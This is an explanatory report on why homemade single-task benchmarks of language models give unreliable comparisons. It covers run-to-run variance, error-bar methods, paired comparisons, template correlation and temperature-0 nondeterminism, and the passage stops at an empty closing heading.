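# Homemade single-task benchmarks for language models: why their comparisons are unreliable and what to check before trusting one

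## What homemade benchmarks are and why people make them

A homemade benchmark is a test of language models that a person or a small team writes for their own use. Some consist of a hundred questions and an automatic scorer, others of one favourite problem. People most often use them to decide whether to switch to a newly released model.

TryAI, a website where people chat with models and compare them, ran a typical homemade benchmark in July 2026, the week xAI released Grok 4.5. *We made Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, and Claude build the same apps* (2026) describes how TryAI gave Grok and three rivals the same request, to build a single web page with a 3D Rubik's Cube that scrambles and solves itself. Each model had one attempt, plus one retry if its page failed to render, and the testers opened the pages in a browser and played with them. They declared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable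 5 joint winners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drew a single dark face instead of a cube. Grok's first page had a title and buttons but no cube, and its retry produced a clean, colourful one. TryAI next asked for a "particle gravity sandbox", an animation of dots that swirl around wherever the user clicks. All four models managed it, and TryAI gave the round to GPT-5.5 on looks.

People often run such contests when a new model is released. In *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark*, Mehta (2026) describes seeing the same five demonstrations all over his feed within an hour of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, including a copy of Minecraft made from one prompt and a ball bouncing in a rotating box. Later that month, a Tom's Guide journalist gave two new flagship models five prompts in *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Claude Opus 5.5 with 5 everyday prompts* (2026) and reported in the headline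 that "it wasn't even close".

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people about the practice, which they call vibe-testing. About 82% had done it. About 65% typically compare different models' outputs, but only 39% re-run the same prompt to see whether the answer changes. Half improvise their prompts each time, and 18% keep a "golden prompt" they use to quickly judge any new model. Nearly all the respondents were technical people recruited through social media, so the figures describe enthusiasts more than the public.

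### The basic terms

A *task* is one problem given to a model, with fixed instructions and a way to grade the result. A *run* is one attempt by one model at one task. TryAI's cube is one task, and Grok did two runs of it. Anthropic (2026) calls a run a "trial", and its engineers do several per task because a model's output varies between runs.

Part of that variation comes from the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next token (a word or word fragment). A second setting, the *effort level*, controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen the same drawing prompt at two effort levels. At "high" it used 5,311 tokens and cost 3.99 cents. At "xhigh" it used 31,477 tokens and cost 23.61 cents, about six times as much.

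A higher effort setting can also make results worse. *Make No Mistakes* (2026), an experiment by the site jock.pl, shows what various models produce from a one-line request for a to-do app. At the "max" setting, every Claude model in the collection used its entire 128,000-token allowance on reasoning and never began the app. Testing only at that setting would have wrongly suggested that Claude can't write a to-do app.

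The *harness* is the software that gives a model its task, runs its tools, sets limits and records the result. It matters most for an *agent*, a model that works in steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Each model works inside the command-line harness that its developer supplies, so the score depends on both the model and the harness.

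The last part is the *grader*, the person, program or other model that turns an output into a score. TryAI's graders were people using a browser. A language model used as a grader is called a *judge model*.

### One favourite problem, or a hundred

A *single-task benchmark* consists of one task, or of a few near-copies of one task. It is the form that this report mainly examines, and people recommend it in earnest. AI Singapore's *How to Develop Powerful Internal LLM Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that a team working in a rarely used programming language have each model build one application, such as the card game Solitaire, and it asks for a numeric score so that the team can rank the models. (For a question-answering chatbot the same guide suggests collecting a series of real user prompts, which is a better idea.)

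The best-known alternative is the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's personal suite of nearly 100 tests, which he took from his own conversations with chatbots (*My benchmark for large language models*, 2024). The tests include translating a Python function into faster C, explaining deliberately compressed JavaScript, turning English sentences into database queries and writing an interpreter for an assembly language he had just invented. When a request depended too much on its context to be graded automatically, he wrote a new question that kept the essence of the original.

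Carlini also built a small language for writing tests as chains of steps. One test asks for a C program that draws an American flag. The harness extracts the code from the model's reply, runs it in an isolated container and asks a vision model which flag the resulting image shows. The test passes if the answer contains "United States" or "USA". Other tests just run the code or look for a certain string in the reply. In a test he calls useless but fun, a model turns ten film titles into emoji and then has to guess the titles from its own emoji, so the model being tested is also part of the grader.

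A lucky answer to one question moves the total score in a suite of this size by about one percentage point, but in a single-task benchmark it determines the entire result. Carlini's suite is broad but does not measure general ability. It covers research code and the odd programming projects he does for fun. He calls it "a benchmark for me" and does not want people to use it in serious academic work.

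### The case for testing models oneself

People who make their own benchmarks complain mainly that public ones don't test the kind of work they do. Carlini found public benchmarks full of problems that a teacher might set as homework, whereas he mostly wants a model to start a project, modify existing code or answer something that is hard to look up. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer Edward Yang (2025) looked at the three coding benchmarks in Google's headline table for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two drew on programming contests and teaching exercises and the third on bug fixes to existing projects, which Yang considers a small slice of what people do with these models. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of the users who answered the question had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its published scores, and they most often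 said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their own workflow.

The gap between what public benchmarks test and what people use models for may have widened as scores rose. The media company Every (2026), in *Evals for Everyone*, noted that two leading models had scored 96% and 93% on a test of graduate-level science, which is weak evidence of whether either could edit a newsletter to the house style. Every is building a personal benchmark for each employee. Its head of evaluations concluded from his own that a smaller, cheaper model could handle much of his daily work.

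Makers also distrust scores that everyone is trying to raise. Yang blames the long focus on contest-style problems for models that would ace a job interview at a big technology company but fail badly at real tasks. A simpler worry is contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) recounts how this concern led companies to set up tests with private questions, but those companies have financial interests of their own. A person who keeps a test on their own disk avoids that conflict of interest and much of the contamination. Carlini, however, does not mind if a model has memorised the answer, because he only wants it to be correct.

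Homemade benchmarks can also be cheap to run. Yang estimates that testing a new model on his costs a few dollars. Writing the tests takes more labour, but he collects them as he works. When a leading model fails a request he thought it should handle, he considers adding that request to the benchmark, and the failed attempt shows him what the test has to catch. Codefi's *MyBench* offers to automate the collecting with a 45-minute interview, in which an AI agent asks about the user's work and turns the answers into a private test suite.

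The owner of a small test can also read every output, and many people will do so when there are twenty transcripts rather than thousands. In Carlini's table of results, each cell opens the output behind the score, so a reader can see how the model failed.

These are good arguments for keeping a private collection of tasks from one's own work. Nobody else is likely to assemble one. Ethan Mollick, who studies how organisations use AI, made that point to companies in a post that Willison (2024) quoted. But the Minecraft clone and the bouncing ball are public, and hardly anyone needs them for their job. Yang offers his benchmark as a replacement for asking models to drop a ball inside a rotating hexagon.

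### From "better here" to "better for my work"

Suppose model A produces a better result than model B on someone's favourite problem, and that person moves their work to A. They have inferred from one result that A is better for their work. This inference depends on five assumptions, and if any of them is false, the conclusion may be wrong.

Comparing models on a single task usually relies on the assumption that the task represents other tasks. In TryAI's contest, GPT-5.5 could not draw a whole cube on one prompt but made the testers' favorite sandbox on another, so someone who had tried only one prompt would have judged it very differently depending on which one they chose. The assumption does little harm when the test matches the work the model will do, as for a firm that needs the same kind of form processed all day. In other cases, the relevant evidence comes from scoring many models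 on many tasks and checking how well their ranking on one task predicts their rankings on the rest.

**A single-run comparison assumes that other runs would give similar results.** But the same Grok model produced both a blank page and a clean cube from the same prompt. Yang observes that rerunning a failed prompt at a temperature above zero can make it pass. Measuring how often this happens requires repeating a task many times with nothing changed, then using statistics to turn the spread of results into a margin of error.

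Testing models with a single prompt assumes that the result will hold for other wordings of the same task. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote 100 short programming problems to sound like particular users, then had judge models pick the better answer from each user's point of view. When the user was a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons with the original wording and 77% with the problems rewritten in a beginner's voice. With neutral rewordings it won 6%, so most of the change came from what the new prompts revealed about the user or asked for. The size of the swing is uncertain, because the judge models agreed poorly with human annotators on the personalised prompts. The result still supports making a benchmark from the prompts one would really type, rather than relying on a verdict from somebody else's prompt.

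Comparing models by their grades assumes that the grades reflect real quality. TryAI's testers acknowledged that the sandbox round came down to taste. Automatic graders apply fixed criteria, which can miss quality. Carlini's flag test would pass an ugly flag as readily as an attractive one, and Anthropic describes a model that failed a test as written although its solution was better for the user. Audits, in which people recheck the outputs and the answer key by hand, show how often a grader is wrong.

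A fair comparison needs a setup that treats both models equally. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from Anthropic engineer Buleandra in which a newer model outscored an older one on a test involving database queries. The newer model tended to cap the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. Small differences in treatment are easy to miss. TryAI's retry rule gave Grok a second run because its page was blank, but gave none to GPT-5.5, which had drawn one face of a cube. Sometimes no setup is obviously equal. In McPheeters's StarCraft test, Gemini 4 Argon ran at "high", the top effort level it offers, and every other model ran at "max". Researchers measure how much such differences matter by keeping the model fixed and varying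 the harness, the effort level or the limits.

### Three uses of a test

How much the assumptions matter depends on what the test is for.

Someone may make a benchmark only to learn how a model behaves. Carlini found that several models could recognise that an obfuscated program prints the first 20 prime numbers, but none could identify a file in uuencode, an obsolete way of writing data as text. He didn't need to rank the models to learn this, and a single good answer is enough to show that a task is possible. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026) similarly advises developers of new agents to follow hunches and use the agent themselves at first, then add formal evaluations later to catch changes that make it worse.

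A test can also rule a model out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that rank highest on its own index of model capabilities. An employer with the same standard can rule out all six for such tasks without knowing which came closest. A test used this way must set a task the model would really have to do and grade it fairly. The failure must also recur, as Grok's blank page shows.

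Ranking models is the most demanding use of a homemade benchmark. All five assumptions must hold for both models, and the gap between their scores must be larger than the variation from run to run. The choice of tasks can also bias the ranking. Yang adds only problems that a leading model has failed, which is a sensible way to find weak spots but a poor way to compare that model with a rival. McPheeters gave each model five one-hour runs, and three models finished with scores between 37 and 39, which he called functionally tied. A single run of each would probably have produced an apparent ranking of those three.

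## What statistics says about one task and a few runs

Suppose model A solves a task 70% of the time, model B solves it 50% of the time, and each gets one run. The probability that A succeeds and B fails is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The probability that B succeeds and A fails is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. In the other half of cases, both succeed or both fail, and the test has no winner. So when the test has a winner, the winner is the worse model 30% of the time (15 cases out of 50).

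Running each model five times improves the odds only modestly. A gets more successes in 64% of contests, B gets more in 16%, and the rest are ties. Even with 20 runs each, B comes out ahead about 7% of the time. A 20-point gap is large, and the smaller the gap, the closer the result is to chance.

### How much a few runs reveal

In practice the tester doesn't know the true success rates and has to estimate them. If a model succeeds in four runs out of five, the natural estimate is 80%. The textbook way to put an error bar on it starts from the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one:

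standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of runs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, and five runs are too few to rely on this. For four successes in five, the formula gives an interval from 45% to 115%. For five in five, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail.

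The Wilson score interval, published in 1927, has neither fault. It contains every true success rate that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = (z/2n) √( 4np(1 − p) + z² ) / (1 + z²/n)

Four successes in five runs give an interval centred on 67% with a half-width of 29 points, or about 38% to 96%. The model might fail more often than it succeeds, or it might almost never fail. Five successes in five runs give an interval from 57% to 100%, and one success in one run gives 21% to 100%.

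Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the textbook formula for error bars does on small tests. They simulated 80,000 benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, each for an imaginary model whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. The textbook formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short. Wilson intervals did well at every size. The textbook formula also failed on a real, public tool-use test with 20 questions, where it gave some models error bars of zero width and others error bars that went past 100%.

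Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method that takes only a few lines of code. It first treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the probability distribution for the success rate is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). For four successes in five runs, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 36% to 96%, nearly the same as Wilson's interval.

The Bayesian method can also give the probability that one model is better than the other. If A succeeds and B fails in a single run each, the probability that A is better at that task is five in six, or 83%. But this assumes that every success rate is equally likely for each model, which implies an average gap of 33 points between two models. People usually struggle to choose between models that are much closer than that. More runs may also add little. If A succeeds in four runs out of five and B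 in two out of five, the probability rises only to 88%.

Statisticians disagree about when the textbook confidence interval becomes acceptable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts it above about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues would avoid it below a few hundred, and they give no exact threshold because the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests. At 100 questions the choice makes little difference (92.5% coverage instead of 95%). At five or ten questions the textbook interval can be absurd, and there is no good reason to use it.

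### Why more runs of the same task are not enough

The intervals above describe success on one task, but someone choosing a model for their work wants to know about many tasks, most of which they haven't written down. To connect the two, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a huge, unseen pool of questions that would have served equally well.

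A model's score s on one task in one run then has two parts:

s = x + ε

Here x is the model's average score on that task over endless runs, and ε is the luck of this particular run. The luck averages out to zero on every task, so it is uncorrelated with x, and the two variances simply add:

Var(s) = Var(x) + average of Var(ε)

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data noise comes from which tasks were picked, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same task differently on different runs. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the variances from these two sources always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate across the pool, but either source can account for any share of that total.

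Two models can both average 50% in different ways. The first always solves half of the tasks in the pool and never solves the rest, while the second solves every task half of the time. The total variance is 0.25 for both, but it is all data noise for the first model and all prediction noise for the second. A tester who runs the first model ten times on one task will see ten identical results and may conclude that the test is very reliable, but a randomly chosen task is as likely to produce ten failures as ten successes.

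Real tasks also differ in this way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set contains word problems about small tables of data, and the other contains questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on a given table problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next. A single table problem would therefore give a steadier result than a single logic question, but it would be a worse guide to how the models do on the rest of its set.

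With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

( data variance + prediction variance / K ) / n

Extra runs shrink only the second term. Miller gives an example where task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, which makes the data variance 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. With only one task, the standard error is 50 points after one run and 29 points after unlimited runs. Ten tasks with one run each reduce it to 16 points. For a fixed number of runs of one model, adding new tasks always reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones in this formula, though someone has to spend time writing each new task, while repeats cost only money.

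The larger problem with a single-task benchmark is that its owner can't estimate the data noise, which is how much scores vary between tasks. That takes at least two tasks. (The usual formula divides by n − 1, which is zero for one task.) The owner can easily estimate the prediction noise by running the same task again, but an error bar calculated from those runs leaves out the data noise, which repetition doesn't reduce.

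Sometimes performance on other questions doesn't matter. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance. A learner who can answer those questions doesn't need to worry about others. A firm that needs the same form processed all day is in a similar position. NIST calls performance on exactly these questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all questions like them *generalized accuracy*. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

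Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a model give the same answer every time. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 100%. The prediction noise disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, so the result may not apply at the temperature people will actually use.

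### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If A and B attempt different tasks, one of them may simply get the easier set. If they attempt the same tasks, the tester can subtract B's score from A's on each task and study the differences. This is a paired comparison, and its variance is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the two models do well and badly on the same tasks, as language models usually do. Pairing therefore removes much of the noise without extra runs, if the tester has kept the result of each task and not just the totals.

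Wang measured how much variance pairing removes, using results from more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. With one run per task, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a task was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. Without pairing, it would be about twice that. Wang attributes this to most tasks being either easy for both models or hard for both, so that success rates cluster near 0 and 100%. If two models have the same success rate u on a task, their results differ only by chance, with a variance of 2u(1 − u). Averaging that over a distribution with this shape, Beta(p, 1 − p), gives exactly p(1 − p).

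The rule has exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which the models do little better than guessing. It also comes only from tests with right and wrong answers. Still, anyone can use it to estimate a margin of error before running any tasks. The table assumes that both models succeed about half the time and that each gets one run per task.

| Number of tasks | 95% margin on the gap between two models | True gap that the test would detect 80% of the time |
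|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 40 | 15 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 7 points |

Chance alone could easily produce a measured gap smaller than the margin in the middle column. The last column is larger because a test with a 10-point margin will miss a true gap of 10 points half the time, when chance pushes the measured gap below the margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. When both models succeed about 90% of the time, the figures in both columns shrink by 40%, but the gaps between such models tend to be small too. The first row is only a rough guide, for the reasons Bowyer and colleagues give. For a single task, the same formula gives a margin of 98 points.

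Even Carlini's suite of nearly 100 tests, then, can't reliably separate two models that score within ten points of each other, if each test gets one run. Smaller gaps need far bigger tests. At a success rate of 50%, detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time takes about 2,200 tasks with one run each. Miller arrives at 969 for a case with no prediction noise at all. (His stated assumptions actually lead to about 730, because he writes one of the variances as 1/9 where his own formula gives 1/12.)

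Counting wins across several benchmarks is no substitute for checking whether each difference is larger than the noise. In an example from Miller with two invented models, Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three benchmarks. The only difference that stands out from the noise is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on 5,000 maths problems. Dreadnought has a larger lead of 3.1 points on a 164-question coding test, but the interval around it runs from a 7.2-point lead to a 1-point deficit.

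In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) took the results of hundreds of models on well-known benchmarks, kept only a few questions, and checked whether the model that did better on the full benchmark still won. They counted a small test as reliable if it picked the better model at least four times out of five, a looser standard than statistical significance. Ten random questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, met that standard only for models about 20 points apart on the full exam. With 250 questions, a gap of two points was enough. Among 32 models of the same size, 25 questions from a harder version of the exam were too few to rank about half of all pairs reliably.

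A small set of questions can distinguish models better if the questions are well chosen. One method selects questions by analysing the answers of many earlier models, and its best ten MMLU questions could distinguish models whose scores were about three points apart. But the method requires many past results on the same benchmark, which don't exist for a new homemade test.

#### What pairing and re-running can achieve together

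Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them. If the tester compares only the overall scores, the gap must reach 11 points to count as significant. Either pairing the results by problem or averaging many runs of each problem lowers that threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The combination works so well because pairing cancels the difficulty the models share and averaging evens out the luck. In most of Wang's data, prediction noise made up more than half of the variation left after pairing. That is encouraging for anyone with a few dozen tasks, since re-running them is much easier than writing hundreds more. A very sensitive test can also detect differences too small to matter, so a tester still has to decide how large a difference would justify switching models.

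Pairing and averaging don't make a single-task comparison reliable. The noise that remains comes from model A being relatively stronger on some tasks and model B on others. GPT-5.5, for example, was weak on TryAI's cube and strong on its sandbox. A test with only the cube can't reveal such reversals, however many times each model attempts it.

### Do harder tasks make up for having fewer?

Many people feel that one very hard task is as good a test as a hundred easy ones, because a model can't produce a working compiler by guessing, as it can with answers to multiple-choice questions. Wang takes this intuition seriously. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one.

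But such successes are unlikely. On a task that hard, both models will almost certainly fail, and the tester will learn almost nothing about which is better. If the task is easy enough to be useful in an ordinary afternoon of testing, which model succeeds first could be due to luck. Wang concludes that small, hard tests must meet the same statistical standard as any others once the initial surprise has passed.

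A test with few tasks can partly make up for it by recording more about each one. A job interviewer may set only one or two hard problems but watches how the candidate works through them, whereas an automatic test may run an agent for hours and record only a pass or a fail. Wang thinks smaller and harder tests will have to extract more information from each task. People who read the transcripts of their own tests already do some of this, as does a numeric score like the one in McPheeters's StarCraft test. The extra information still describes performance on only one task.

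### The fewest tasks that can settle anything

The exact sign test does not assume that results follow a bell curve, so it suits very small tests. The tester discards every task on which both models succeed or both fail. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any remaining task. The p-value is the probability that equally good models would produce a result at least as lopsided as the real one, in either direction. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

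Suppose the models differ on five tasks and A wins all five. The probability of five coin flips all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Even this strongest possible result is above 0.05, so the models must differ on at least six tasks for any result to be significant. Winning six out of six gives 0.031. If A loses one task, it must win at least eight others, since 7 to 1 gives 0.07. With 20 differing tasks, 15 to 5 is enough.

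These are only the tasks on which the models get different results, and a test needs many more in total. By Wang's rule, two similar models that each succeed half of the time will differ on about a quarter of the tasks, so a tester needs around 24 tasks to expect six differences. If the models succeed 90% of the time, the tester needs about 67. This is one reason an easy homemade test stops being informative as models improve.

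Repeated runs can show that model A is better than model B at one task. If A succeeds in five runs out of five and B in one out of five, Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates, gives a p-value of 0.048. If A succeeds in only four and B still in one, the p-value rises to 0.21. More runs can strengthen the evidence about that task, but the task still counts as only one win in a sign test, which compares how many tasks each model wins.

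Someone who must pick a model today can reasonably pick the one that scored higher, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because such a result doesn't show that the models are equal. If the two cost the same and switching is easy, a choice that is right 70% of the time is better than a coin flip. The evidence has to be stronger when switching means rewriting prompts, retraining colleagues or paying several times as much.

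### Near-copies of one task

Some people try to strengthen a favourite test by writing variations on it, such as the same puzzle with different numbers or the same app with a different theme. This adds tasks, but they are not the independent draws that the formulas above assume.

Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school maths problems, by turning 100 existing problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. This gave them 50 sets of 100 problems. A model's accuracy varied between sets, from about 69% to 81% for one small model. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that this variation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues thought noteworthy, is unsurprising. The small model had solved 74 of the 100 original problems, and the Wilson interval around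 that score runs from about 65% to 82%. If anything, the sets varied less than sets of independent problems would. The post's likely explanation is that answers to problems from the same template are correlated. All 50 sets used the same 100 templates, so the variation between them left out most of the data noise.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small maths model on sets of 100 problems drawn from different numbers of templates. When the problems came from 100 templates, the model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When they came from ten templates, with ten versions of each, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

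Survey researchers have long used a correction for this called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates, so ten versions of each of ten templates are as informative as about 13 independent problems. Five versions of one template are as informative as about 1.3, and adding more versions can never raise that above 1/ρ, or about 1.35.

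Tasks that only share a subject are much less alike. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs in 12 open-source projects, and ρ was under 0.04 for a typical agent. Forty bugs from two of those projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. A programmer who tests models on bugs from two of their own projects may therefore lose fairly little information, while someone who uses forty versions of one bug may learn hardly more than they would from the first.

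Both values of ρ come from particular models and benchmarks, and a homemade test will have its own. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correction from the test's own results. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, they made the error bars about three times wider. This method works with hundreds of groups but is unreliable with few, and it can't estimate the correction from one group because there are no others to compare it with. When Qiu drew 40 bugs from a single project and applied a resampling version of the method, none of the resulting intervals contained the true score. The information needed for the correction has to come from outside the test, for example from earlier models' results on a wider range of tasks.

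Five tasks with 20 runs each produce 100 results, but those results aren't all independent. Miller advises averaging each task's runs first, then calculating the standard error from the five averages.

### Trying many models and reporting the best

The margins above apply to one comparison planned in advance, but people who enjoy testing models usually run more than one. If two models are equally good, a comparison at the usual significance threshold has up to a 5% chance of producing a false winner. Over 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, the chance of at least one false winner can reach 64%. The same applies if the tester compares the same two models under 20 different prompts and remembers the most striking result.

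Picking the top scorer also tends to favor a model that got lucky. Suppose ten equally good models each attempt ten tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each. If their results are independent, the top score will average 7.4, and 43% of the time it will be eight or more. Someone who chooses the winner may then be disappointed when it goes back to succeeding half the time, and may even suspect that the company has quietly made it worse.

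A model that succeeds half the time will succeed 75% of the time if the tester allows a second attempt after a failure. A rule like TryAI's, under which only Grok got a second run, can change a ranking.

The simple Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons the threshold becomes 0.005, which requires nine wins and no defeats in the sign test. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks often makes more sense, because the luck that helped it win won't carry over. Wang also allows for the number of comparisons when judging a whole collection of results. If no real differences existed, about 5% of all pairs would still fall below 0.05, so a handful of significant pairs among a hundred is very weak evidence of real differences.

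### What the formulas cannot check

All of these calculations assume that the tasks were drawn at random from the ones that matter. Miller calls that pool hypothetical, and the tasks in most benchmarks were never sampled from it. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that researchers average over a published benchmark's prompts as if they were a random sample of real use. They generally are not, and the mix of prompts that matters depends on the use.

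Homemade tests are closer to how their owners use models, but they are rarely random samples of that use. People choose a task because a model once failed it, because the result looks impressive, or because they can judge it at a glance. They easily forget requests that a model handled without trouble, even if those are most of what they ask in a week.

Adding more tasks doesn't correct a biased selection. In Qiu's SWE-bench experiment, choosing projects with equal probability, although some contain many more bugs than others, shifted the average score by three to four points. Qiu could measure the shift only because results existed for all 500 bugs. The owner of a homemade test has no such complete set. If they collect 400 tasks of the wrong kind, the margin of error will shrink to five points, but the average will still describe the wrong kind of task, and the owner won't be able to tell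 from the scores.

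## Experiments that run the same model on the same task repeatedly

Estimating prediction noise requires measuring how often a model's result changes when the task and setup stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 attempts to fix software bugs. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and three open models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and Mistral's much larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. In each harness, it attempted every task ten times at its developer's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0.

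Most researchers do one round and report its score. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten identical rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. The table gives each configuration's average score and standard deviation, the typical distance between one round's score and the average.

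| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

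If scores vary between rounds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good agents run for one round each will score more than two points apart about a third of the time. Developers often announce improvements of that size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine rounds for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference, and 36 rounds for a one-point difference.

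*CausalOdyssey* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, includes something close to a placebo test. One agent in its system ranks the possible diseases, and other agents then check and explain the ranking. Removing these later agents can't affect the ranking, but the whole system was rerun after each removal. The share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. Someone who didn't know how the system worked might have concluded that the agent writing the explanations was lowering accuracy.

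### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

At temperature 0 a model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Yet in none of the six pairs in the table is the standard deviation smaller at temperature 0. (Ten rounds are too few to show that it is really larger.)

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1000, because each 4 would be rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1010. A model calculates its token scores from many such sums. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

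Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes changes in the order of addition between identical requests mainly to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and its software may add numbers in a different order, and so round them differently, depending on the size of the batch. The answer to a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the service is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still vary for the user, whose request lands in a different batch each time.

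Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also got different outputs at temperature 0 when they changed the number and type of graphics processors. Batching can also change the output, but does not always. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes sending one prompt to a small Qwen model alone and in four batches. In a batch of eight, the answer diverged at the 58th token from the one the model gave when the prompt was sent alone, but in the three larger batches it stayed the same.

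Engineers can prevent the batching problem, and Willison (2025) links to code from Thinking Machines Lab that addresses it. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine could use the code, but a customer of a hosted model generally can't control how the provider batches requests.

Temperature 0 can also produce misleading scores. Using it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, but hardly changed Devstral-2's. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by more than ten points at the recommended temperatures but lost by three at temperature 0. A tester who chose temperature 0 to make scores repeatable would still have seen them vary, and would have picked the wrong model for normal use.

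### How small differences grow

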